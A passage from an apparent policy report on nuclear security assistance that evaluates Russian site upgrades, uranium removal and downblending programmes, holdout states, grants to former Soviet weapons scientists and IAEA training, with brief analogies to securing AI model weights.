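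The department has already handed over some of this work. By August 2024 it had equipped and trained 19 Ukrainian teams to collect evidence after a nuclear incident, and Ukraine is now training more. It also handed over the management of data from radiation sensors, along with 30 user licences that somebody will have to pay to renew after three years.

Other work has no documented plan for a handover. Officials expect Ukraine to take over the radiation monitors at border crossings in 2028, and the protection of radioactive sources once the fighting ends or the situation stabilises. They check whether Ukrainian agencies are ready, but they had not written down how the results would affect the handover. One programme's check has 47 yes-or-no questions about the country and 38 about each site. Officials told GAO that the war made planning difficult, partly because under martial law they were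 working with different agencies from the ones that would take over in peacetime. GAO thought a plan the department could revise would still be better than none. The department agreed to formalise its plans, as appropriate, by 30 September 2025.

The handover to Russia had a set date, a list of requirements and regular ratings, and it still failed because relations between the two governments broke down. Ukraine wants the help to continue, but the paperwork is missing. A donor government can fix the paperwork by itself, but it cannot guarantee that for 20 years its successors will provide money and the recipient will remain willing to cooperate.

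### Did the upgrades reduce theft?

The best evidence comes from the early years. Between January 1999 and September 2000, a panel of eight specialists from the national laboratories reviewed 30 Russian sites. They judged that the new systems were reducing the risk of theft at 22 sites and had achieved little or nothing at six. They thought it was too early to tell at the other two. Among the failures, two institutes had put their equipment at the outer perimeter instead of near the material, and a third had fitted strengthened doors that did not work. At Tomsk-7, the team had protected material that posed little danger.

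The panel worked mostly from documents and meetings with the project teams and did not usually visit sites. GAO visited nine sites and found strong vaults, working cameras and guards watching the screens, but at three it saw problems that a list of installed equipment would not have shown. One site left a gate to its central store open and unattended all day so that employees would not have to use the combination locks. At another, guards ignored the metal detectors when the visitors set them off. The third had new containers that bolted to the floor, but some were empty because the staff still kept material in the old ones.

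Most specialists believe that the programme helped. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, judged that without the American money the situation in Russia would "undoubtedly" be far more dangerous. That judgment is counterfactual, and it was made when Russia's economy was in decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Smuggling and International Terrorism* records a more sceptical view, that crime and corruption made such programmes unworkable in Russia. The open gate gives the sceptics some support, but the concrete blocks at Mayak are evidence against their view, since they had little resale value and were too heavy to lift by hand.

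None of this evidence measures theft, and a count of known thefts would not reliably show whether the upgrades reduced it, because better inventories also reveal more of the thefts that occur. Suppose that thieves would have succeeded twice in ten years without the upgrades and succeeded only once with them. If the old paper records reveal half of all thefts and the new inventories reveal every one, officials will learn of one theft in either case, even though the programme halved the number of thefts.

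Because thefts are rare, a decade without one is only weak evidence that the upgrades worked. If thefts happen at random, a country that averages two per decade will still have none in about 14 percent of decades, and a country that averages one will have none in about 37 percent. Russia's economy and policing also changed over the same years, which would have affected theft with or without American equipment.

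A donor can learn more by testing the defences directly. Inspectors could make unannounced attempts to carry a harmless radioactive sample past an exit monitor, or set off an alarm and time the guards. Repeating the tests each year would show whether the system still worked after the warranty ended. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, developed a broader measure for the programme, with 30 elements including alarm tests and guard performance, but the department decided it was too complex and slow to use.

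The department then tried cameras that would let Russian officials check that guards were at their posts and following procedures. In 2002 it bought 367 of them for Rosatom's sites before Rosatom had agreed to install them. Rosatom refused, and by the end of fiscal year 2006 the department had paid about $270,000 to store and maintain the unused equipment.

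## Removing dangerous material instead of guarding it

A building that holds no weapon-usable material needs no vault, exit monitors or spare parts. Donors have therefore also paid to remove material, or to dilute it until nobody can make a bomb from it. Downblending mixes highly enriched uranium with less enriched uranium until the share of uranium-235 falls below 20 percent, and usually below 5 percent for power station fuel. Thieves couldn't reverse this because they don't have an enrichment plant.

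### The airlift from Kazakhstan

The 600 kilograms of uranium that the Soviet navy had left behind in Kazakhstan was stored at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk. It was enriched to more than 90 percent, the level that weapon designers prefer. American officials learned of it in autumn 1993, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995), which describes the building as poorly protected. Andy Weber, a diplomat at the US embassy, heard about it first. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that he and an engineer from the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee went to see it in March 1994.

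Moving the material took until November. A Pentagon team arrived in August to study the roads and find a runway for the C-5, the largest aircraft in the US Air Force. Meanwhile, American agencies argued over who would pay, diplomats argued over whether to ask for Russia's approval, and Kazakhstan held out for fair compensation, according to the Manassas Journal Messenger's *U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country*. According to Kazakh accounts, President Nursultan Nazarbayev had started the project himself and Russia knew all about it.

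The trucks left the plant at about three in the morning (Kassenova 2022, *Project Sapphire*). On 21 November 1994 the Americans moved 581 kilograms of uranium (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*) to Oak Ridge. According to The Astana Times' *Project Sapphire*, they used three C-5 aircraft, and the Energy Department later diluted the uranium for civilian use under IAEA monitoring.

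The operation emptied only one store in Kazakhstan. The United States and Kazakhstan have since removed or diluted another 210 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in the country.

### Buying 500 tonnes of Russian weapon uranium

In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy uranium from dismantled Russian warheads over 20 years. Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of it, enough for about 20,000 warheads, for use as fuel in American power stations. Two state-run companies, Russia's Tenex and the United States Enrichment Corporation, signed the contract in January 1994. According to the Arms Control Association, the deal was expected to be worth about $12 billion. *Megatons to Megawatts*, by the American company's successor, Centrus, puts the value at $8 billion and says that all 500 tonnes had been diluted by December 2013.

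Dilution turned the 500 tonnes of weapon uranium into more than 14,000 tonnes of ordinary power station fuel, or about 28 tonnes for each original tonne. If the weapon uranium was 90 percent uranium-235, it contained 450 tonnes of that isotope, about 3.2 percent of the fuel, and the weaker uranium mixed with it supplied a little more. The fuel was enough to supply about 10 percent of American electricity, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013).

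Based on Centrus' figure, the United States paid about $16,000 per kilogram of weapon uranium, or $400,000 for the 25 kilograms that GAO counts as enough for one bomb. At that price, the uranium from Ulba would have been worth about $9.3 million as fuel, a rough guide to what Kazakhstan could have asked for on commercial grounds.

The deal was far cheaper for the US government than a grant programme of the same size would have been, because utilities bought the fuel. Centrus says the programme therefore cost taxpayers nothing, but that leaves out the cost of monitoring. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that also runs removals, monitored the dilution in Russia, which ran at 30 tonnes a year, according to an undated NNSA description.

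The deal also avoided the problem at Krasnoyarsk, where the Pentagon built a plant to dispose of rocket fuel and Russia then found a better use for the fuel. Here, commercial use of the material was part of the agreement. Russia earned money by delivering it and the buyer had customers for it, so neither government had to rely on the other's goodwill for 20 years.

The purchase covered at least two-fifths of all the highly enriched uranium the Soviet Union had made, based on GAO's estimate of Soviet production. But it included only uranium that Russia had already decided it could spare. After 2013 the American company kept buying Russian fuel under a new contract, but that fuel came from commercial enrichment, not warheads, according to World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes*.

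### New fuel for research reactors

Universities and laboratories use small reactors to make neutrons for experiments and isotopes for medicine. Many of these reactors ran on highly enriched uranium, often supplied by the United States or the Soviet Union, because it packs a lot of uranium-235 into a small core. Removing spare fuel from a site does little good if its reactor will need more of the same fuel next year. So since 1978 the US Energy Department has been helping owners switch to fuel enriched to less than 20 percent, and then send the old fuel back to the country that supplied it.

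Fuel enriched to just under 20 percent needs about four and a half times as much uranium as 90 percent fuel to contain the same amount of uranium-235, and it has to fit in the same space. The hard part is developing a new material that is dense enough in uranium and can survive in the reactor.

Converting a reactor at Kyoto University to a new fuel took a decade. NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) describes how American and Japanese researchers developed a uranium-molybdenum fuel for two of its three cores. South Korea turned the alloy into powder, and a French company pressed it into hundreds of pieces. The university had sent back 45 kilograms of highly enriched uranium by August 2022, more than three years before NNSA announced the conversion. The reactor stopped operating in 2021, and in December 2025 it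 was still waiting for the Japanese regulator's permission to restart.

Makers of medical isotopes were another large group of highly enriched uranium users. Around 2000 they were using 40 to 50 kilograms a year to produce molybdenum-99, which hospitals use in millions of scans annually. In 2012 governments promised that the main producers would stop using highly enriched uranium by 2015. The producers missed that deadline, but NTI's *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026) reports that the industry now uses none.

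The Energy Department counts 111 reactors and isotope plants converted or confirmed as shut down by September 2025, two more than a year earlier. Six powerful American research reactors are not among them. In its 2026 budget request, *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2025), the department asked for no new money to convert them, citing higher priorities, but Congress provided money for the work.

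### How much has been removed

In a statement of 8 May 2026, NNSA said that since 1996 it had removed, or confirmed the disposal of, more than 7,350 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from dozens of countries (NNSA 2026). That total excludes the 1994 airlift and the Russian purchase, which was 68 times as large.

The pace has dropped. In December 2018, NNSA (2018) reported a total of more than 6,725 kilograms, an average of about 300 kilograms a year since 1996. Over the next seven and a half years, the average was about 85. NNSA planned to deal with only 20 kilograms in fiscal year 2026 and plans 15 in 2027.

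Venezuela is the latest country to give up its material. Research at its RV-1 reactor ended in 1991, and the remaining 13.5 kilograms of uranium stayed there for another 35 years. After the US energy secretary visited in February 2026, a joint team packed the uranium less than six weeks after first inspecting the site. The team drove it 100 miles to a port, and a British ship took it to the United States. The technical work could probably have been done at almost any time since 1991, but the two governments had not agreed to it.

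In another shipment announced in 2026, Japan sent the United States 1.7 tonnes of fuel from a closed research facility. This shipment was much heavier but matters less here because the uranium was enriched to less than 20 percent.

The number of countries cleared depends on the definition. NNSA counts a country as free of highly enriched uranium when less than one kilogram remains. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, lists 34 countries plus Taiwan as cleared by 2024 in *Highly enriched uranium*, so Venezuela would be the 35th country. The panel found at least a kilogram in civilian use in 22 other countries. NTI, which also counts plutonium, lists 24 countries with weapon-usable material.

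Counting sites is more useful for judging the risk of theft, because each site needs its own guards. The number of sites with highly enriched uranium fell from 131 in 2007 to 85 in 2022, according to NTI's *Strengthen Norms Against Use of Highly Enriched Uranium* (2023), but it fell by only two after 2020.

The remaining material is also expensive to remove. The Department of Energy's budget request for 2027, *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, includes $68.9 million for removals, or about $4.6 million for each of the 15 kilograms planned. This overstates the cost per kilogram, since the money also pays for emergency teams, exercises and new transport casks. But even a tenth of that figure would be nearly 30 times what the United States paid per kilogram for Russian weapon uranium.

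### What owners got in return

Kazakhstan and Russia sold their uranium, but states that give up research reactor fuel usually receive replacement fuel instead of money. Libya gave up fresh highly enriched fuel in 2004 and received 14 kilograms of low-enriched fuel in December 2005, according to RFE/RL's *Russia Delivers Low-Enriched Uranium To Libya* (2005). Because Libya still had fuel for its reactor, the exchange was easier to accept than a simple removal.

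Some owners also got better research facilities. The Kyoto cores can now test several of the fuels designers want for new power reactors, and NNSA calls the facility the most flexible in the world for this purpose. The United States benefits too, because its companies need the test results. The 2026 budget request limited replacement fuel and other incentives to countries that are not high-income. The 2027 request does not mention that limit.

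Governments could offer prestige for very little money. Between 2010 and 2016 the United States and its partners held four summits on nuclear security, where leaders announced what they had given up. Japan returned Kyoto's uranium because of a promise it made at the 2016 summit. South Korea, which hosted the 2012 summit, offered to invite Belarus if it removed its uranium first. Prestige is a weak incentive for a leader who doesn't mind being left out, and the offer ends when the summits do. Holgate observed in 2025 that most of the joint commitments from the summits were dormant.

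### Three owners who refused or stalled

South Africa seems the state most likely to refuse permanently to give up its weapons-grade uranium. In 1990 technicians took the highly enriched uranium out of the apartheid government's nuclear weapons and cast it into ingots. About 220 kilograms of it was still at the Pelindaba research centre, west of Pretoria, when the Center for Public Integrity published *South Africa rebuffs repeated U.S. demands that it relinquish its nuclear explosives*. In November 2007 two groups of armed men got through the fences, and one group reached the alarm station before staff fought back. The South African government called it an ordinary burglary, but American officials thought the raiders had come for the uranium.

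In August 2011 President Obama wrote to President Jacob Zuma, offering to help turn the stock into reactor fuel and to publicize the deal at the next summit. Zuma replied that South Africa needed the material and could protect it. In 2013 Obama proposed a smaller deal for a different stock, the uranium in old reactor fuel, offering 350 kilograms of new low-enriched fuel worth $5 million in exchange. Technical experts discussed it, but Zuma never accepted.

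South African officials gave several reasons for keeping the uranium. It had been used to make medical isotopes, a business that brought in $85 million a year, and someone might find another use for it. They also resented lectures from a country with thousands of warheads. "People who smoke can't tell someone else not to smoke," said Abdul Samad Minty, who had run nuclear policy for most of two decades. Some told the American ambassador that the pressure came from a belief that Africans could not be trusted with nuclear material.

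The commercial reason is the weakest. South Africa had already begun to make its isotopes with low-enriched uranium, and at the price Russia got, its 220 kilograms of highly enriched uranium would be worth about $3.5 million. The political reasons are harder to answer with money. Xolisa Mabhongo, a former ambassador to the IAEA, doubted that any incentive would work. "It's our property," he said. Minty's argument would have had more force if Congress had gone along with the American decision to stop converting US reactors. Still, South Africa has been willing to improve protection, and in 2024 it ratified the amendment that requires states to guard nuclear material at home.

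Belarus used its uranium to bargain. In April 2010, President Alexander Lukashenko, who had been left out of the first Nuclear Security Summit, declared that he would keep it. In December his government promised to give up all of it by the 2012 summit, having already sent about 85 kilograms to Russia. After the United States imposed sanctions over Lukashenko's crackdown on opponents and his ties with Iran, Belarus stopped the remaining shipments on 19 August 2011. Pomper (2011), in *Bringing Belarus Back to the Table*, reported that nearly 100 kilograms of fresh highly enriched uranium were left, 40 of them enriched to 90 percent.

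American officials wanted to treat the uranium and the sanctions as separate questions. Lukashenko had no reason to agree, because Washington's interest made the uranium valuable to him. It still has some use as a bargaining chip. Pozirk's *Łukašenka's bargaining chips for Washington*, published in September 2026, lists it alongside fertiliser and political prisoners.

Libya delayed the removal of its last highly enriched uranium. In November 2009 a joint American and Russian team was preparing to fly the remaining 5.2 kilograms, contained in used fuel, to Russia in seven casks. On 20 November Libyan officials told the team to stop, although the governments had signed an agreement, and the Russian plane left empty. According to an American memo quoted in The Moscow Times' *Memos Reveal US Libya Standoff Over Uranium* (2010), the experts had seen "only one security guard with a gun" at the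 site. The American embassy asked Libya to send more guards and remove the loading crane.

Preparing the fuel for transport had made the situation worse. A cable republished by Scoop as *Libya Halts Highly Enriched Uranium Fuel Transfer* warned that if the fuel stayed in the casks for more than three months, heat could crack them and release radioactive material, and that the Russians had no technology for removing it in Libya. Each week of delay therefore put more pressure on the other side. The casks left on 21 December, and Libyan officials at the site never explained the delay. An account in The New York Review of Books attributes it to Muammar Qaddafi's anger at being refused two requests, which is plausible but hard to prove.

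A donor can avoid the risk of transporting highly enriched uranium by diluting it on site. NNSA has developed a mobile system that melts the uranium with less enriched material, and plans to send it to Norway in fiscal year 2027 to treat the country's last stock. IFE, the Norwegian institute involved, points out that this removes transport, the most vulnerable stage. On-site dilution does not help if the owner wants to keep its highly enriched uranium.

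### When removal pays for itself

In a hypothetical case, removing the material from a site costs $20 million, while guarding it costs $5 million upfront for equipment and $1 million a year for upkeep. After 15 years, the total cost of guarding reaches $20 million, and removal is cheaper from then on.

Discounting the upkeep to its present value favours guarding. At an interest rate of 3 percent, the payments add up to $15 million only after about 20 years. At 7 percent they never do, because $1 million a year forever is worth only $14.3 million today.

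But guarding leaves some risk of theft, and a fair comparison should count that risk as a cost. In the earlier example, a theft does $1 billion of harm. If a guarded site still has a 0.1 percent chance of a theft each year, that risk adds an average of $1 million a year to the cost of guarding. The last column of the table includes it.

| Interest rate | Years until removal is cheaper, counting payments only | Years until removal is cheaper, counting the risk of theft |
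|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 7.5 |
| 3% | about 20 | about 9 |
| 5% | about 28 | about 10 |
| 7% | never | 11 |

The risk matters more than the interest rate, but nobody knows what it is. The direct costs are easier to estimate, and on those alone removal may not be cheaper for small sites. The American upgrades at research reactors cost about $440,000 each, much less than the $5 million assumed here, though that excludes what operators spend on guards.

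The result also depends on who pays. A donor that buys the equipment and three years of upkeep spends $8 million, and the owner pays for guarding after that. For that donor, removal costs $12 million more, which it never recovers, even if removal saves money for the two countries together. The owner saves $1 million a year from removal, but only if it would otherwise have spent that on guarding. An owner that lets its alarms decay saves almost nothing by giving up the uranium, so the owners of the worst-guarded sites may have the least financial reason to agree.

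### Whether only removal lasts

Many people in the field regard removal as the only lasting result of nuclear security aid, because alarms need upkeep every year and a removal only has to succeed once. The Energy Department calls it "permanent threat reduction". The most common example is Ukraine, which gave up its highly enriched uranium more than a decade ago. NTI notes that if Ukraine had kept it, buildings with weapon-usable material could now be caught in the fighting.

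The usual objection to removal is that it works only for material its owner does not value. The uranium at Ulba was left over from an abandoned programme, the uranium in Venezuela had been idle since 1991, and Russia had already decided to dismantle the warheads whose uranium it sold for fuel. More than 1,300 tonnes of highly enriched uranium remain worldwide, most of it in military stocks. The 7,350 kilograms on NNSA's list are less than 0.6 percent of that. Holgate writes that the remaining civilian holders seem unwilling or unable to give up theirs.

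The reply is mostly right about the limits of removal, but it understates what removal has achieved. Owners tend to guard unwanted material badly because nobody there would miss it, so the stocks that donors can most easily obtain can also be among the easiest to steal, as at Ulba. Donors can also change how much an owner values its material. Isotope producers wanted highly enriched uranium until engineers showed that they could do without it. That doesn't always lead to removal, since South Africa kept its uranium even after changing its isotope production. Removal also works only for material that exists in one place at a time, so nobody could remove AI model weights once a thief had copied them.

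Removal is also permanent only if the owner doesn't make more. Holgate wrote in June 2025 that Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, beyond any credible civilian need, and that the world could not be confident where 400 kilograms of it were. Kazakhstan has since offered to store Iran's enriched uranium as part of a peace deal between Iran and the United States. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* reports that the uranium would go to the Ulba plant, from which the United States removed highly enriched uranium in 1994.

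## Paying and training people

Governments can't remove weapons scientists' knowledge from a country the way they can remove uranium. From 1994 donors paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that they would have less reason to sell their skills abroad. Donors have also paid to train the guards, inspectors and technicians who protect nuclear material. Both kinds of work cost little compared with vaults and dismantling plants, and it is hard to tell what either achieved.

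### The science centres in Moscow and Kyiv

When the Soviet Union collapsed, its weapons institutes employed an estimated 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists, many of whom then lost their pay or their jobs. In February 1992, US Secretary of State James Baker and Russian President Boris Yeltsin met in the Kremlin and announced a centre to help such scientists move to civilian projects (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow that year. In 1993, the United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine agreed to set up a sister centre in Kyiv.

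GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) describes the grant process, from the proposal to the payment into the scientist's bank account. A team at a weapons institute proposed a project, such as an anticancer drug or a way to clean up pollution. Its own government had to approve the proposal and certify that the senior members had weapons expertise. The centre then sent it to the donors. In Washington, officials from three departments checked it against US policy, outside scientists judged its merit, and other reviewers looked for military uses. One proposal, for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, was turned down because the rocket could also have launched several warheads. For a March 2001 meeting of the Moscow centre's board, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals, found that 92 met its criteria, and had enough money for 31.

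Once the centre had signed an agreement with the team, it checked the project's quarterly financial reports and paid the scientists directly into their personal bank accounts. The institute got no more than 10 percent of the project's cost for overheads such as heating. The payments were tax free, which avoided the tax problem the US Energy Department had when it paid Russian institutes to guard uranium. A senior scientist earned $20 to $22 a day, when the average wage was about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine.

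Few of them worked on the projects full time. The table shows how many days senior scientists spent on American-funded projects in 2000 and the most they could have earned at $21 a day.

| Days worked in 2000 | Senior scientists | Share | Most they could earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 3,156 | 48% | $1,050 |
| 51–100 | 1,773 | 27% | $2,100 |
| 101–150 | 961 | 15% | $3,150 |
| 151–200 | 447 | 7% | $4,200 |
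| More than 200 | 207 | 3% | $4,620 |

Fifty days of grant pay came to more than the average Russian earned in a working year of 220 days (about $880), so even a small grant could support a family. But the donors knew little about what the scientists did with the rest of their time. The agreements let the scientists go on working for their institutes, including on Russian nuclear weapons. Auditors had to give 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit and could see only the project's records. The most serious violation that staff in Kyiv had found was by a scientist who claimed pay for days he had spent in hospital, which he paid back.

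By March 2001 the donors had put $328.5 million into projects at the two centres, including $159.3 million from the United States and $104.6 million from the European Union. The projects had employed about 21,000 senior scientists, or between 28 and 70 percent of the total, depending on which estimate of the total is right. Spending averaged roughly $15,600 per senior scientist over seven years, which also covered equipment and the pay of junior colleagues. Four biological institutes under Russia's Ministry of Defence had never submitted a proposal, so the projects had not reached the people who perhaps worried American officials most.

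Later totals for the Moscow centre differ. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* counts more than $850 million in grants over its first 17 years. The centre's own *Fact Sheet* says Russia had benefited from about $1.5 billion by 2015. Some of the gap may be money other than grants.

### Would the scientists have gone?

The best evidence on whether the grants changed anyone's mind is a survey by Deborah Ball of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin. In *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, published by PONARS Eurasia, they wrote that before the survey they had seen no evidence that such programmes were effective. Their *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) reports that one-fifth of the scientists surveyed would consider working in a "rogue" state.

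Ball gave more detail in a December 2004 lecture, which the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue* summarises. The survey covered more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied and been refused, and 38 percent had never applied. Among those without a Western grant, 25 percent said they were willing to move to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work, compared with 12 percent of those with one. Women, older scientists and those living around Moscow were less willing. Having done weapons research made no difference. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

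With about 300 people in each group, a gap of 13 points is roughly four times what chance would typically produce. However, the figures aren't quite consistent. Two equal halves with rates of 12 and 25 percent would give an overall rate of 18.5 percent, but Ball gave 21.

A bigger problem is that the grants did not go to scientists at random. Those who won them probably had stronger records and more Western contacts, and so had better options than working for North Korea even without the money. The fairest comparison would be with the 70 or so applicants who were refused, but the lecture summary groups them with scientists who never applied. Grant holders also had a reason to give the answer Western donors wanted to hear, particularly since the State Department's science centre programme paid for the survey. The Ministry of Atomic Energy kept the researchers out of its institutes, so the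 survey missed the main nuclear weapons laboratories.

A scientist who is willing to consider a move also needs an offer and a way out of the country. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the biological weapons institute at Obolensk, wrote in a memoir that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy. He reportedly got no response. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, retells the story and adds that about 300 scientists from the Soviet biological weapons organisation had emigrated, and that no one knew how many had gone to countries of concern.

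If the grants caused the whole difference in the survey, paying 100 scientists changed the minds of 13. At $15,600 a scientist, each changed mind cost $120,000. That would be cheap if even one of the 13 would otherwise have helped to build a weapon, but a waste if none of them would ever have received an offer.

The grants did nothing to stop scientists from spreading their knowledge without leaving home. Parrish and Robinson (2000) argued that the danger had shifted from scientists emigrating to institutions in the former Soviet states training foreign specialists. In July 1998 the Russian government shut down a programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg.

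### Who received the money

The US Energy Department ran a similar programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which paid its scientists through the science centres but chose its own projects. It aimed to create permanent jobs and required an American company to share the cost. In December 2007 GAO reported on 97 of these projects, which had paid 6,453 people a total of $25.1 million. More than half of these people, 3,472, had not claimed any weapons experience. They received $10.1 million, about $2,900 each, compared with roughly $5,000 each for those who had. At least 972 of those paid had been born in 1970 or later and were too young to have done much for the Soviet weapons programme.

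GAO picked the projects by judgment and used those with complete payment records, so the shares may not hold for the whole programme. But the department could not have produced more reliable shares, because scientists declared their own weapons experience and their institute and ministry certified it. The Russian government refused to supply résumés, and three officials from the American national laboratories said that Russian law forbade even asking participants about their backgrounds.

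Officials at Livermore argued that young scientists belonged in the programme, because weapons expertise passes from one generation to the next. But officials at 10 of the 22 weapons institutes where GAO held interviews said the money helped them to attract and keep younger staff, who might otherwise have emigrated to the West. Emigration would have been the better outcome for an American programme meant to reduce the threat from weapons.

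Most of the permanent jobs never appeared. Physics Today's *US Research Grants Are Critical to Former Soviet Weapons Scientists* (2003) reports that companies feared their investments would be expropriated, and that visitors had to give 45 days' notice to enter a closed city and might still be refused. The physicist Frank von Hippel thought it was fair to call the science centres a welfare programme, though one "of critical importance". The Energy Department claimed that its own programme had created 2,790 long-term jobs, but it had not checked them. It counted 350 jobs at one institute, where officials knew of 160, most of them part time.

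By 2007 the Energy Department still had no plan for ending its programme. The State Department's plan for the science centres let an institute "graduate" once it could, for example, pay salaries regularly and attract other funding. The Energy Department was still paying for 35 projects at 17 institutes that had already graduated.

### How the Moscow centre closed

Russia ended the Moscow centre's work in the country, although the donors wanted to continue. On 11 August 2010, President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree to withdraw. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin quits 1bln aid for weapons program* quotes Russia's ambassador in Washington, Sergei Kislyak, who had negotiated the centre's founding: "The mission has been accomplished." By then Russia was pumping more oil than Saudi Arabia and regarded foreign aid as an embarrassment. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general at Harvard, said that the security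 services of both countries also worried that scientists would let state secrets slip.

Americans disagreed about what the centre had achieved. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, thought its support for weapons institutes probably cancelled out any good it did. In 2008 Congress had objected that some institutes receiving American money were also working on Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr. Ryan replied that Russia's arms industry was a much smaller worry than the weapons programmes of Iran and North Korea, and Matthew Bunn, also at Harvard, called the grants a "lifeline" in the 1990s. Both sides could be right about different decades, since a grant that kept a hungry scientist at home in 1995 may have subsidised a working weapons laboratory in 2008.

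The centre had to wind down 355 Russian projects worth about $155 million. According to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*, the Moscow office stopped work after 15 July 2015 and the headquarters moved to Astana, Kazakhstan. The centre now works in about 100 countries and runs workshops and training as well as research projects. The Russian government has accused it of helping to develop biological weapons. The centre replies that Russia approved the projects, and that 206 of them were Russian biotechnology projects worth $86 million.

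### Training centres

A Nuclear Security Support Centre is a national institution that trains the people who guard, regulate and account for nuclear material. It may also give technical help, such as maintaining radiation detectors, and scientific help, such as identifying material that police have seized. The Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 led to many more of these centres, also called centres of excellence, partly because a new centre was easy for a leader to announce. Japan, China and India all promised one at the first summit.

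Japan opened its centre in December 2010 inside its atomic energy agency, north-east of Tokyo. The Japanese government pays for it, and it teaches Japanese staff as well as officials and operators from other Asian countries. China's centre in Beijing opened in March 2016, shortly before the last summit. China paid for the building and the United States helped equip it. The centre trains Chinese staff and hosts foreign ones, including at an IAEA workshop on transport security in October 2024.

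Pakistan's training centre is at Chakri, near Islamabad, under the military-led organisation that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. In December 2024 the IAEA held an international workshop there on threat assessment, which teaches officials to describe the attackers that a site must be able to stop. Pakistan lets few foreigners near its nuclear sites, but it can invite them to the centre because there is no weapon-usable material there. Training can continue where other cooperation is impossible. In July 2024, nearly ten years after Russia had ended most nuclear security work with the United States, the IAEA ran a course in Obninsk and St Petersburg on protecting radioactive material.

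The IAEA set up a network of support centres with 29 member states in 2012, and by the end of 2024 the network had representatives from 71. Six regional and subregional groups meet to set priorities and look for ways to collaborate, and the network's leaders plan courses and exchanges several years ahead. The IAEA coordinates this work, but each government decides what its own centre teaches.

The agency's own centre at Seibersdorf opened in October 2023 to teach what national centres mostly can't, using equipment that few of them have. In its first full year it hosted 50 events for over 700 participants and experts, or about 14 people each. Its catalogue had 28 courses and workshops, including one on theft by employees that uses a three-dimensional model of an imaginary plant and one on the radioactive sources that hospitals use to treat cancer. The agency is building an operations centre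 there to teach staff to detect cyberattacks as they happen, which is closer to what an AI developer would need than training on physical barriers.

### What training achieves

Attendance is the easiest part of training to measure. From 2022 to 2024, 8,760 people from 186 countries took part in the IAEA's nuclear security training. These figures don't measure whether participants learned anything or improved procedures at their sites.

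Participants also rate the courses, and the average was 4.75 out of 5 in 2022, 4.76 in 2023 and 4.74 in 2024. Ratings this high and steady make it hard to tell a good course from a poor one, and participants may enjoy a course without learning much.

Testing people before and after a course measures learning more directly. The April 2026 timetable of the nuclear security school that the IAEA runs with ICTP (2026), a physics institute in Trieste, includes a 15-minute "pre-test" on the first morning. A second test at the end can show a gain, but some of it comes from having seen the questions before, and nobody knows how much will last. If the average score rises from 50 to 80 during the course and falls to 65 within a year, the last-day test shows a gain of 30 points, twice the 15 that lasted.

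In 2024 the IAEA also surveyed about 2,800 people six months after their training. It reported that they had learned things they could use at work and that practical exercises added value over lectures, but it gave no percentages. A separate assessment of its computer security courses found that 97.6 percent of participants "applied or intend to apply" what they had learned, and 52.4 percent had worked on updating or writing security or emergency plans. The second figure is more useful because it measures something people did. Both percentages would fit a survey of only 42 people, so the sample may have been small.

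After its 2024 conference on nuclear security, the IAEA sent a questionnaire to participants in the technical sessions, and 41 percent replied. About three-quarters of the respondents said they had used, or meant to use, what they had heard. If none of the other participants had used it or meant to, the share among everyone surveyed was only 31 percent.

None of these measures replaces testing a site's defences directly, for example by timing its guards' response. To separate the effect of a course from other changes, a donor could run the same tests at similar sites whose staff were still waiting to take it. The donor would need access to the sites, which it doesn't need for training alone.

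### Keeping trained people and trained centres

Trained people also leave. If a site trains 20 people and loses 15 percent of them a year, about nine are left after five years, and the site has to train three new people every year to keep 20. The IAEA therefore runs courses for people who will teach others, including seven at Seibersdorf in 2024. For a course of this kind in Vienna in August 2026, it asked each state to name one participant and said it generally could not pay for travel. At the same turnover, the chance that a single trainer is still there after five years is 44 percent. If a state sends two, the chance that at least one remains is 69 percent. Poor states need the training most but may struggle to send even one person.

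Turnover would probably be worse among staff who protect AI model weights, because training in computer security qualifies people for better-paid jobs in almost any industry, while training in uranium accounting mostly qualifies them for the job they already have. A donor that paid for good courses in a poor country could end up mainly training staff for banks and foreign technology companies.

With so many centres, some courses overlap. In the year to June 2025 the IAEA ran workshops on threat assessment in Pakistan, Senegal, Kenya, Sri Lanka, Moldova, Cameroon and Uzbekistan. This overlap may not be waste, since four were national workshops and each country has its own threats. The evidence that Seibersdorf has drawn courses away from other places is stronger. The agency held about 33 international training events in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but 34 of the 58 were at Seibersdorf and only 24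 elsewhere. Training events at its partner institutions, called Collaborating Centres, fell from 24 to 16. The European Union describes its members' national centres as complementary to Seibersdorf.

Most support centres have kept running since the summits ended because their host governments pay for them. No host government pays for Seibersdorf in this way, and in July 2025 the IAEA was still considering how to finance it in the long term. Some of the support is small, such as the €100,000 that Belgium gave in 2025 (FPS Foreign Affairs, *Belgium supports civil nuclear development that helps us move forward*, 2026).

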